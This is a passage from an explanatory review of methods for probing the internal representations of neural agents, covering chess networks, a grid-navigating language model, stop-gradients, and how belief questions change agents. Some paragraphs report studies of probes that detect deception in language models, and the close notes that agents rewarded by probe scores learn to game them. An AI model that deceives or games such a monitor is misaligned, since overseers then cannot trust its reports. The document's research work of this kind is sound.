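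In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They say the cases found in practice come from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The original paper gives the reply some support, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where one can rotate the hidden layer so that the supposedly false direction becomes the one that carries the signal. But they argue that real networks do not allow this as freely, because the rotation would have to mix separate components.

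The dispute is largely about what makes an explanation faithful, and a probing study can use the checks without settling it. Patching the whole component and patching without the unread part both take little compute. These checks matter most when the researcher has searched for the direction with the largest effect. A probe's direction is less prone to the problem because it wasn't chosen for its effect, but the problem returns if the researcher tries many layers and strengths and keeps the edit that works best.

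### Chess networks trained without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson had a different test for whether an agent uses a concept. They trained new networks that never saw the concept and let them play. Their agent was Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. They compared a linear probe, a probe with two hidden layers and a probe made of decision trees, each trained on a million positions from human games.

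They began with an autoencoder, whose information content they could control. An autoencoder compresses its input into a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The input was a chess position encoded as 768 yes/no entries, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour, and the narrow layer had only 32 activations. After training, the network got 99.73% of the entries right, which leaves about two errors per position. They probed for whether White has a queen and whether White's queen stands on its starting square. Anything a probe can read from the reconstruction must have passed through the 32 activations. Yet as training went on, the linear probe's accuracy at the narrow layer first rose and then fell, while its accuracy on the reconstruction kept rising or stayed at 100%. The probe with hidden layers followed the true trend. A researcher who had only the linear probe would have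 thought the network was losing information that it was still passing on. Linear decodability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to use a variable.

For the main experiment, they chose six concepts and trained one new Stockfish network for each, leaving out every training position that contained the concept. This removed less than 14% of the data in every case. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against a regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. The loss in playing strength is given in Elo points, the usual measure.

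| Concept left out of training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

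The researchers invented the last concept to be irrelevant, so it serves as a control, like a random direction in a removal test. Leaving out positions with that concept barely weakened the network, so a smaller or slightly altered dataset does not by itself make a network much weaker.

They also checked whether the restricted networks had changed in the expected way, by fitting a simple formula that predicts each network's evaluation from the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued a queen at about half a pawn less. The one trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, but the one trained without examples of a knight-pair advantage overvalued the second knight.

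Probe accuracy on the regular network was highest for the queen and lowest for the five pawns. For the four concepts in between, it was a poor predictor of Elo loss. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally decodable, but leaving out the bishop pair lowered Elo more than twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. The next table gives the correlation across the six concepts between Elo loss and three versions of the probe score.

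| Probe | Regular network | Minus restricted network | Minus untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Subtracting the restricted network's score raised the correlation for every probe. The score was clearly lower in the restricted network for the two most important concepts, so training on those positions had made these concepts easier to read. For the other concepts, the two networks' scores were nearly the same. With the hidden-layer probe, the difference between the scores predicted a left-out concept's Elo loss with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.8 for the unadjusted score.

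With only six concepts, the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and the one around 0.92 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The subtraction helped with all three probes, but these intervals are too wide to establish that it helps in general. The practical gain is also limited, because anyone who has trained the restricted network can let it play and measure the loss directly.

The Elo loss measures how much a network gains from seeing positions with a concept during training. This differs slightly from use, because the regular network might get that gain through a representation other than the one the probe reads. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out positions may also remove other valuable concepts that occur with the chosen one. Editing the regular network's activations would test use more directly, and combining both methods would be stronger than either alone.

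### Usefulness to a new learner

Some researchers probe a network to predict how well a future agent could learn from its activations. Zhang and colleagues did this for encoders, networks that turn Atari frames into activations. They pre-trained encoders on recordings of play, froze them, and trained a new agent on top of each for only 100,000 steps. Fitting a reward probe took ten minutes, while one run of reinforcement learning took 8 to 12 hours, so a probe that predicts how well the agent will learn saves hours of computing.

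Probes for an expert's next action predicted later play less well than the reward probes did, and the action probes' scores had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 with two measures of performance. But the reward probe could not reliably rank encoders with similar scores. Two encoders that scored 67.4 and 67.7 on it led to agents with mean performance of 0.50 and 0.83, respectively, where 1 is human level. Their order reversed on median performance (0.45 and 0.38).

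This is a reasonable use of probes, and it needs no intervention because the new agent's performance is the test. But it measures what a learner could do with the information, which can differ from what an existing agent does with it. In the key example, a new output layer trained on the same two activations could learn to try the handle only when the agent has the key. The 98.7% probe score is a good sign that this would work, even though the original agent's actions do not depend on *b*.

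## Whether a decoded map is what the agent believes

When an agent makes a mistake, it may have acted sensibly on a false picture of the world or chosen badly despite having an accurate one. A probe that could read this picture would let an observer tell which happened. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (first published February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with a language model that navigates grids. They use decoded variables to make claims about the model's beliefs, and they report enough numbers for readers to check the intermediate steps.

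### The grid-world study

The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and the model replies with up, down, left or right. The 300 test grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from empty rooms to dense mazes. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path to the goal.

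Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again after it had reasoned. Their probe takes these activations and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lies outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produces a map.

At layer 15, before reasoning, a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The paper reports 39.1% as the linear probe's average, but the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues lists it as the probe's score on 15 × 15 grids alone, the highest of its five scores. On 7 × 7 grids, the linear probe scored 20.3%.

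The table shows the nonlinear probe's performance, in percent, on the two most important cells. Recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels "goal", and precision is the share of cells labelled "goal" that are the goal.

| Grid | Agent: recall | Agent: precision | Goal: recall | Goal: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 100 | 20 | 99 | 30 |
| 11 × 11 | 85 | 21 | 83 | 15 |
| 15 × 15 | 72 | 12 | 87 | 7 |

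These figures imply that the probe labelled about 12 cells (0.87 / 0.07) as the goal on the largest grids, most of them close to the real goal. After reasoning, accuracy on 11 × 11 grids fell from 75% to 60%, and precision for the agent's cell fell from 21% to 5%.

The researchers then used the most probable cells for the agent and the goal to work out the shortest paths on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model "non-linearly encodes a coarse spatial map", and that a substantial fraction of its failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

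### Why the linear probe had to fail

The linear probe's low score is no evidence of a nonlinear encoding, because a linear probe with this input could not draw such a map from any encoding. For each cell type it adds up weighted activations, a multiple of *x*, a multiple of *y* and a constant. The lead of "goal" over "open" is therefore

*D*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*h*) + *px* + *qy*

where *A*(*h*) depends on the activations, and *p* and *q* are fixed once the probe is fitted. For a given moment, *A*(*h*) is the same number for every cell. The cells where "goal" beats "open" thus form a half-plane, everything on one side of a straight line. Different activations can shift the line but never turn it.

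Such a probe cannot label a single cell "goal" and all the cells around it "open". *D* at any cell is the average of its values at the left and right neighbours, so if the probe labels both neighbours "open", it also labels the cell between them "open".

Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells has one activation per cell, equal to 1 if the goal is in that cell and 0 otherwise. These activations encode the goal's location linearly. The table compares a probe with separate weights for each cell to one that takes the cell number as an input.

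| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True content | open | open | goal | open | open |
| Agent's activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead of "goal", separate weights | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead of "goal", cell number as input | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The second probe also labels cells 4 and 5 as the goal. Other weights would move the boundary or switch which side is labeled the goal, but none would label only cell 3 as the goal.

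Walls cause the same problem. The probe cannot label both sides of a room as wall and the middle as open, so it cannot correctly map even an empty room. The example grids in the study's prompts have a border of walls, which in a 7 × 7 grid takes up 24 of the 49 cells. Labeling every cell "wall" would then score at least 49%, more than twice the linear probe's 20.3%.

A hidden layer lets a probe combine the activations with the coordinates to look up a particular cell. The probe needs to do this even when the agent's encoding is perfectly linear. The gap between 39% and 70% therefore reflects the format of the probe's input and doesn't show how the agent encodes the grid.

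A fair linear test would give each cell *i* its own weights:

scores for cell *i* = *Wᵢh* + *bᵢ*

Arghal and colleagues describe their design as loosely inspired by that of Li and colleagues, who, as Yuan and Søgaard point out, trained 64 independent probes, one per Othello square. The linear probe of Nanda and colleagues also had separate weights for every square. Giving each cell of a 15 × 15 grid its own weights would require 225 sets, and hence many training grids and careful regularisation. To decode only the goal, a linear probe could choose among the 225 cells. As in Othello, relative labels would also be worth trying, such as "three cells up and two to the left" of the agent.

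Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) later ran a test of this kind on the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in *Represented but Not Used*. The model explored 5 × 5 grids in which it saw only neighbouring cells, while the prompt kept a record of what it had seen. A linear probe with separate outputs for each cell predicted whether the cell was free, blocked or not yet seen. It was right for 96.3% of cells and got the entire map right 72.2% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common label for each position was right for about 61% of cells and never got an entire map right. The result shows that GPT-OSS-20B can hold a linearly readable map at the end of a prompt. It doesn't settle how the model encodes a 15 × 15 maze, because these grids are much smaller and the probe did not have to find the agent or the goal. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) also reports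 linear representations in small transformers trained only on mazes, where the activations of a single token encode the maze's connections.

Another hint comes from the February study, which also trained probes to predict the number of steps to the goal, a task that requires no coordinates as input. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one on this task. Its *R*² was 0.42 against 0.40 before reasoning and 0.47 against 0.36 afterwards, although the nonlinear probe's average error was somewhat smaller.

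### A coarse map or a coarse probe

The decoded map is blurred around the agent and the goal, and some of that blur comes from the probe. The published instructions by Arghal and colleagues for preparing the probe's data include balancing the cell types within each trajectory, which makes goals far more common in that data than they really are. Balancing makes the probe overestimate how likely the rare class is, as it did with the rare valid actions in the planner study. A little uncertainty is then enough for the probe to label a whole patch of cells as "goal", which gives high recall and low precision.

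Balancing matters less when one takes only the most probable cell. That cell was exactly right about 80% of the time on 7 × 7 grids but only 20% to 40% of the time on 15 × 15 grids, so some imprecision is real. The probe could still be the source, since it must pick a single cell using two coordinates and a modest hidden layer. Fitting a separate probe for each grid size raised precision for the agent and goal at every size and substantially lowered recall on grids of 11 × 11 and larger, even though the agent's activations were the same.

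### Whose errors the map contains

The researchers trained the probe to predict the true grid, regardless of what the agent believes. Suppose an agent always places the goal one column too far to the left. The probe will learn to shift it one column to the right, and the agent's false belief will never appear on the decoded map. The agent's irregular errors do appear, but the map alone can't be used to distinguish them from the probe's own errors.

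Studies that probe language models for truth have the same difficulty. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained on true and false statements may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), models gave wrong answers to 39% of the TruthfulQA questions they were most confident about. Probes separated true from false on these questions better than the models' own confidence did, with a median AUROC gain of 0.18 or 0.30 depending on the fitting method. A probe can therefore be right where the model's answer is wrong, and deciding which of the two reflects the model's belief requires further argument.

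The agent's moves fit the decoded map worse than the true grid, at 82.5% against 86.9%. They should fit it better if the map were the agent's belief and the agent acted on it. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal discards the uncertainty in the map, so the moves may be optimal for a nearby cell. On their poster, maps that allow several candidate cells do account for more of the moves, but every extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, which would happen with any map. In the paper, they call a similar approach "a rather loose evaluation".

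Treating the published averages as if they came from one pool of 1,000 moves per grid size gives the following counts, which allow a closer comparison.

| Where the move is optimal | 7 × 7 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|
| On both maps | 888 | 657 |
| On the true grid only | 85 | 130 |
| On the decoded map only | 13 | 128 |
| On neither | 14 | 85 |

On small grids, a move that is optimal on only one of the maps is far more often optimal on the true grid than on the decoded map. This is also more common at the three intermediate sizes, but on the largest grids the two cases are about equally common. The paper also reports an "agreement" figure for moves that are optimal on both maps, but in places it exceeds the share that is optimal on the decoded map, which is impossible because the second share includes the first. The table therefore uses only the other figures.

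### How many mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance

On the largest grids, 128 of the agent's 213 mistakes (60%) would be optimal if the decoded map were accurate, while only 130 of its 787 correct moves (17%) would be wrong. This contrast suggests that the map's errors explain the agent's mistakes, but it could also arise if the two were unrelated.

Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 moves are easy. The agent always gets these right, and the decoded map always implies the correct move. The other 200 are at junctions with two plausible directions. The agent chooses the correct direction half the time, and the map independently favors the correct direction half the time. The agent then makes 100 mistakes, and 50 of them are optimal on the map. Of its 900 correct moves, only 50, or about 6%, are suboptimal on the map. Half of the mistakes therefore seem to follow from false beliefs, even though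 the map carries no information about why the agent made them.

Walls missing from the decoded map could raise the figure further. On 15 × 15 grids, the probe missed about a third of the walls. An agent that heads straight for the goal and runs into dead ends will look sensible on a map that leaves out the walls, whether the agent failed to represent them or the probe failed to decode them.

Shuffling the errors between episodes would show how much of the 57.9% needs explaining:

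1. For each decoded map, record how far the agent and the goal are from their true cells, and which walls are missing or added.
2. Apply those errors to the true grid from another episode, matched for size, wall density and distance to the goal. If the agent or goal lands on a wall or outside the grid, draw a different episode.
3. Count how many of that episode's mistakes are optimal on the altered map.
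4. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the figure for the real decoded maps.

In the junction example, shuffled maps would also account for about half of the mistakes, so the 50% that the real map accounts for would not be evidence of false beliefs. If shuffled maps accounted for 20% of mistakes in the actual study, the decoded maps would contain information specific to the agent's errors. Arghal and colleagues have published their trajectories, activations and decoded maps, so other researchers can run this control.

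The paper's Appendix E.4 reports the reverse statistic, which is the share of moves not optimal on the decoded map that are optimal on the true grid. This share falls from 86.6% on 7 × 7 grids to 61.1% on 15 × 15 grids. It does not supply the missing chance level, because it compares the same moves with the same two maps. The counts above give the same shares to within a percentage point, 85 / (85 + 14) = 86% and 130 / (130 + 85) = 60%, though the averages by wall density do not fit together as neatly. Arghal and colleagues interpret the fall as growing uncertainty in the agent's picture of the world, but the share would also fall if the probe got worse on larger grids. At both sizes, most moves that look wrong on the decoded map are optimal on the true grid, which means the decoded map is wrong in those cases.

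Some of the agent's mistakes probably don't come from a false map. In one variant, the grid contained a useless key. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An agent that has learned to associate keys with progress could make such moves even with a perfect map.

Luo and colleagues found a much sharper separation between knowing and acting. They trained a linear probe to predict the remaining distance to the goal after each possible move, using labels based only on the cells the agent had seen. These labels approximate belief better than the true grid does, though they still describe what the agent should conclude from its information. GPT-OSS-20B chose a suboptimal move in 37.7% of test states, and in nearly all of these (37.5% of all test states) the probe ranked the best move first. Missing information about the moves can therefore explain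 few of the mistakes in that task.

### Whether the agent acts on the map

The decoded map comes from before the model reasons, but the model chooses its move afterwards. In between, it writes text with the full grid still in view, so it can correct an error in the early map or never rely on that map. Map accuracy declines after reasoning, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the model's activations shift towards choosing the next move. The most accurate map they could decode was therefore not the one closest to the move.

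To test for a causal role, Arghal and colleagues patched activations from one run into another. They used pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or goal and shared no optimal move. They patched all the grid's tokens, the tokens of the changed cells, or the last tokens before or after the reasoning. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always did. In a control where both grids had the same optimal move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs.

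The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers. That is plausible, but patching the whole grid's tokens at every layer is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid to read, so its success is weak evidence about how the map is stored. All the patches also replaced entire activations, whereas a test of the decoded map would change only the part that the probe reads, with the controls described in the previous section. The researchers could also have missed smaller effects of the single-layer patches, because they counted only changes of move and not changes in the moves' probabilities. They leave establishing causal links to future work.

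An agent does not necessarily use its map for every move, even if the map is accurate and has a causal role. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board representation still changed the network's late moves as intended, so they suggest that it has several ways of computing a move.

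The plan decoder, a four-layer transformer that predicts the agent's next ten moves all at once, raises similar questions. From activations before reasoning, it got the first move right in 40% of episodes and the first four in 13%. After reasoning, the figures were 54% and 9%. Random guessing, which would get four moves right 0.4% of the time, is a weak baseline because paths often run straight. If an agent has a 60% chance of keeping its direction at each step, a decoder that reads only the first move, with 40% accuracy, and repeats it will get all four right in about 0.40 × 0.6³ = 9% of episodes.

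The researchers had the decoder predict all moves at once so that it couldn't build each move on its previous guesses. It could still work out a route from the positions of the agent and the goal. Training the same decoder on those positions alone would show how much of its accuracy requires a stored plan.

A stronger test of belief would use cases where the experimenter knows the agent's information is false. For example, one could show an agent the goal, move it while the agent cannot see it, and check whether a probe trained on ordinary episodes still predicts the old position. This is not possible on fully visible grids. Arghal and colleagues chose such grids because GPT-OSS-20B often backtracked needlessly or walked into walls when part of the grid was hidden, which made it hard to tell poor ability from a lack of goal-directedness. The benchmark *Theory of Space* instead prompts models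 to write out their map at each step of an exploration. This avoids a trained probe's errors, but the written map may differ from whatever guides the model's next move.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that one kind of probe, with one set of labels and a certain amount of data, did not find the variable at the chosen layer and token. Learning more requires checking that the probe would have succeeded if the variable were there. In the grid study, this would take one extra run, training the same probes on the true grid, written as one number for each cell and cell type, instead of on the activations. The linear probe with coordinates would fail even on the true grid, which would reveal the probe's limitation before anyone drew a conclusion about the model. If the nonlinear probe labelled only 80% of cells correctly from the true grid, the probe itself would probably be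 causing much of the blur in the decoded maps.

A probe can also fail because of the labels or contexts it was trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted truth probes in contexts where a language model's answer and the truth coincided, so the probes could learn either one. When the model was deceptive, these probes still read the truth correctly in the middle layers, but their output was reversed in later layers. The information can still be present when a probe scores far below chance, since reversing the answers of a yes/no probe that is always wrong makes them all correct. The paper recommends fitting such probes on both honest and deceptive examples.

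A probe can miss information that is stored somewhere it doesn't read. After reasoning, the plan decoder got the next move wrong 46% of the time, although Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually chosen its move by then. Either the decoder was too weak or the choice was stored elsewhere, for instance at the tokens of the written reasoning, which the model can read when it answers. A failure to decode the map is also ambiguous, because the grid stays in the prompt and the model can reread it at any time. A negative result is stronger evidence in a recurrent agent that receives each observation only once. If a strong probe can decode a planted copy of the variable but can't decode the variable itself from any part of such an agent's memory, the agent has probably lost it.

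## Ways in which probing can change the agent

A probe fitted to recorded activations cannot affect the agent that produced them. Most of the studies described so far used such probes. Sobotka and colleagues also withheld their probes' predictions from the language models they studied, except in one experiment that tested the effect of showing the predictions to the models.

Probing can change an agent when the probe feeds something back to it, such as a gradient, a line of text, a reward or an edit to the activations. A simple check for plain recording is to run the agent twice from the same random seed, with recording on in only one run, and compare the actions. They should match at every step, so even one difference points to a fault.

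### Gradients from a probe trained alongside the agent

Some researchers train the probe while the agent is still learning. Let *h* be the agent's activations, θ the agent's weights and φ the probe's weights. If one training program minimises both losses together, the total is

*L* = *L*(agent) + *L*(probe)

and by the chain rule the agent's weights change according to

d*L*/dθ = d*L*(agent)/dθ + d*L*(probe)/d*h* × d*h*/dθ

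The last term pushes the agent's weights towards values that make the target variable easier to read. A stop-gradient makes the program treat *h* as a constant when it computes the probe's gradient, which sets the last term to zero. The probe still learns through φ.

A simple example is an agent with one weight, θ, and one activation, *h* = θ*x*, where the input *x* is +1 or −1. The probe predicts *x* as φ*h*, with loss (φ*h* − *x*)². At the start, φ = 1 and θ = 0, so the agent ignores *x*. With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

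| Updates | θ, gradients allowed | Probe loss | θ, stop-gradient | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |

With the stop-gradient, the loss correctly stays at 1, because *h* contains no information about the variable. Without the stop-gradient, the probe gets a near-perfect score, even though the agent had ignored the variable. If the agent's actions also depend on *h*, its behaviour changes too.

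A stop-gradient may not prevent the probe from affecting the agent if one optimiser updates both sets of weights. Many training programs limit the total length of the gradient. Suppose the limit is 3, the agent's gradient has length 3 and the probe's has length 4. The joint length is 5, so the program multiplies both gradients by 3/5, and the agent takes a smaller step than it would have without the probe. Using separate optimisers for the agent and the probe prevents this.

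Researchers can check that the probe is isolated from the agent by computing the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to every agent weight, which should be exactly zero. They can also train the agent twice from the same seed, with and without the probe, and compare the weights after a few hundred updates. For this comparison, the probe needs its own random-number generator, or it will use up numbers that the agent would have drawn.

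### Question answering in a simulated room

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) trained agents both with and without a stop-gradient. The agents explored an L-shaped room containing 50 kinds of object, such as chairs, teddies and buses, in ten colours. Each agent saw only a small image from its own viewpoint and earned one point for each object it visited for the first time. Once it had visited them all, it could earn the points again. Episodes ended at 900 steps. The reward did not depend on an object's shape or colour.

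The probe was a recurrent decoder that started from the agent's memory, took a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and gave a one-word answer. The researchers scored the answer at the last step of the episode, when the object might be out of view. A stop-gradient kept the decoder's training from changing the agent.

One agent was a plain LSTM that learned only from reward. Two others had an additional network that started from the agent's memory and predicted what the agent would see up to 16 steps ahead, given its actions. This network only had to help tell the true future image from false ones in the CPC agent, but had to help generate the image in the SimCore agent. Das and colleagues also trained an agent without the stop-gradient, and a "question only" agent that saw blank images, which shows how accurate guesses based on the question alone can be. The table gives the percentage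 of correct answers for six of the nine question types.

| Question | Question only | LSTM | CPC | SimCore | Gradients allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the red object | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of the chair | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of blue objects | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Shape of the red object near the table | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
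| Colour of the chair near the table | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

On shape questions, the decoder did no better with the LSTM agent's memory than with blank images. The 72% for SimCore is evidence that learning to generate future images puts information about shapes into an agent's memory. The 96% doesn't show this, because without the stop-gradient, training on the questions taught the agent to store shapes. Das and colleagues present it as an upper bound, but a researcher who had left out the stop-gradient by accident could easily have reported it as knowledge the agent gained by exploring.

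The agent's reward would not have revealed the mistake, because every agent that could see learned to explore well, including the one without the stop-gradient. Normal task performance is therefore weak evidence that a probe has not changed the agent.

Letting the gradients through raised some scores but lowered others. On questions about whether an object was present, the agent trained on the questions scored 60%, below SimCore's 72% and no better than guessing from the question alone. Das and colleagues suggest that learning to answer many kinds of question while exploring involves trade-offs.

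The researchers also varied how many steps the decoder ran before it answered. For SimCore, accuracy rose from one step to 12 and then declined. For the LSTM agent, no number of steps brought the decoder above chance. This is unusually good evidence that the LSTM agent's memory lacked the information, because the same decoder succeeded on SimCore's memory, which has the same size and design. For SimCore, the decoder was also well above chance on combinations of colour and shape excluded from its training, and SimCore again performed better in a second simulated environment.

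### Questions that stay in the context

Because a language-model agent can answer questions about its situation, researchers often ask it directly instead of fitting a probe. Asking leaves the weights unchanged, but the question and answer stay in the agent's context, the text it reads before each action, unless someone removes them. They can then influence everything the agent writes afterwards. Even an unanswered question such as "Is the key still in the box?" adds the words "key" and "box" to the context just before the agent decides where to look.

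Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how leaving a language model's first answer visible affects its second. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases on average when the first answer stayed visible, and in 32.5% when they replaced that answer with "xx". When the first answer was visible but the advice was blanked out, it never changed its answer.

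Repeatedly asking an agent about its beliefs could make them look more stable than they would have been without the questions. For example, if the agent says at step 10 that the goal is in the north, and that answer stays in its context, it may give the same answer at step 20 mainly because it can read the earlier one.

Asking an agent about a plan or choice can create one that did not exist before. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so a choice hidden in that state would have been the same in every run. Instead, the model's later answers were spread over the ten options. Once the researchers had added one of the sampled choices to the text, later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. The model could keep to an existing secret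 choice, since it gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9% after a statement that this was its choice. Asking an agent which corridor it plans to take may likewise give it a plan it did not have.

Longer stretches of text can shift both answers and actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to help with risky requests, had them debate the topic with another model for several rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. In a related test, it chose between software tools that each implied a position, and its choice changed in 40.6% of cases. Just reading political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's stated positions. Covering up the sentences most closely related to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so inserted text may affect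 a model even when it is off topic.

Geng and colleagues define a shift as the difference between a model's answer with an empty context and its answer after the accumulated text. The later context therefore excludes the first question and answer, which could otherwise make the model less likely to change its answer, as happened with Gemma. A before-and-after comparison also needs a measure of how often answers would change anyway. Kumaran and colleagues obtained one by hiding both the first answer and the advice, so that any change came from random sampling or the altered prompt.

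Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, put belief questions to agents that carry out household tasks described in text. They added a yes/no question to the agent's history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, without letting it write an answer. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the situation, so they subtracted the same difference measured with an empty history:

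belief = (yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history)

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5 with the history and 1.6 and 0.6 without it, the differences are 1.5 and 1.0, so the belief is 0.5, a mild "yes". The researchers measured it before an action, after it, and after the resulting observation. The histories they list for the later measurements contain only the task, actions and observations, not the earlier questions, so the measurements should not have affected one another.

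The same study shows that inserted text can strongly affect an agent. In 100 cases where an agent had overlooked something it had just observed, the researchers added a description of the true situation to its history. The agents' measured beliefs became correct on average, and they succeeded more often. If a belief question and a correct answer stay in the context, they could help an agent in the same way, and the researcher would then overestimate how well the agent does on its own.

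Sobotka and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they wrote their probes' readings into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Such a change may come from the content of the added text or merely from its presence. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) proposes two controls to separate these effects: a prompt with no section for beliefs and one whose section contains shuffled beliefs. If shuffled beliefs change the agent's play as much as real ones, the content of the beliefs is not responsible.

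### Asking a discarded copy

Researchers can avoid leftover questions by putting them to a copy of the agent:

1. Pause the agent just before it acts.
2. Copy everything it carries forward, which is the text for a language model and the memory for a recurrent agent.
3. Put one question to the copy and record the answer.
4. Delete the copy, and make a new one for each further question, so that no question influences the answer to another.
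5. Let the original continue from where it stopped.

People cannot be copied, so a researcher studying how someone's beliefs relate to their decisions has to get both from the same person, and asking about the beliefs can affect the decisions. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which rewarding people for stating their beliefs accurately affected how they played a repeated game. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give such contamination as their reason for asking language models for beliefs and decisions in separate contexts. In one context, each model gave the probability that a patient had a disease, and in another it chose what to do about the same patient.

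The models' decisions improved predictions of whether a patient really had the disease, even when those predictions already used the models' stated probabilities. The stated probabilities therefore left out information that affected the decisions, though only a little for the strongest models.

When the model reasons in writing before it acts, a copy in a separate context may by chance reason differently from the original. The belief the copy states may then differ from the one behind the original's action. Making the copy after the original has finished reasoning, but before it acts, reduces this problem.

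Questioning a copy also does not guarantee that the answer existed before the question. One way to check is to ask twenty copies of the same state, each with a different random seed. If their answers vary, as in the game with ten options, the agent had probably not settled on one. If they agree with one another and with what the original does next, the answer is much more likely to describe the agent as it was before the question.

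The format of a question can change an agent's answer even when the question is kept out of the record the agent works from. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated doctors who see the same child in turn and write to a shared medical record. It kept its belief questions out of that record and changed only their format. When the simulated paediatrician had to choose between "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes" on whether an infection had triggered the illness, it was neutral at the fifteenth encounter. When it had to name its top diagnosis before choosing, it answered "believes" at the same encounter. When it had to list ten diagnoses first, it named an infection-related syndrome by the third encounter. This was one invented case, but it suggests asking in at least two formats before reporting what an agent believes.

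If a researcher cannot avoid leaving questions in the context, they should also run some episodes without them and others with neutral text of the same length. With only 50 episodes with questions and 50 without, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time could easily lose 10 percentage points without anyone noticing, because the standard error of the difference in success rate is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08, or 8 points. With 500 episodes of each kind, the standard error is 2.5 points.

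### Probe scores as rewards

Probes take little compute to run, which makes them attractive for training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen language model to supply the reward for training another model, and the labels for fitting that probe cost about $2.43. Once a probe's score counts as a reward or a penalty, the agent learns to change the score. A stop-gradient does not prevent this, because reinforcement learning needs only the score's value. It updates the agent's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

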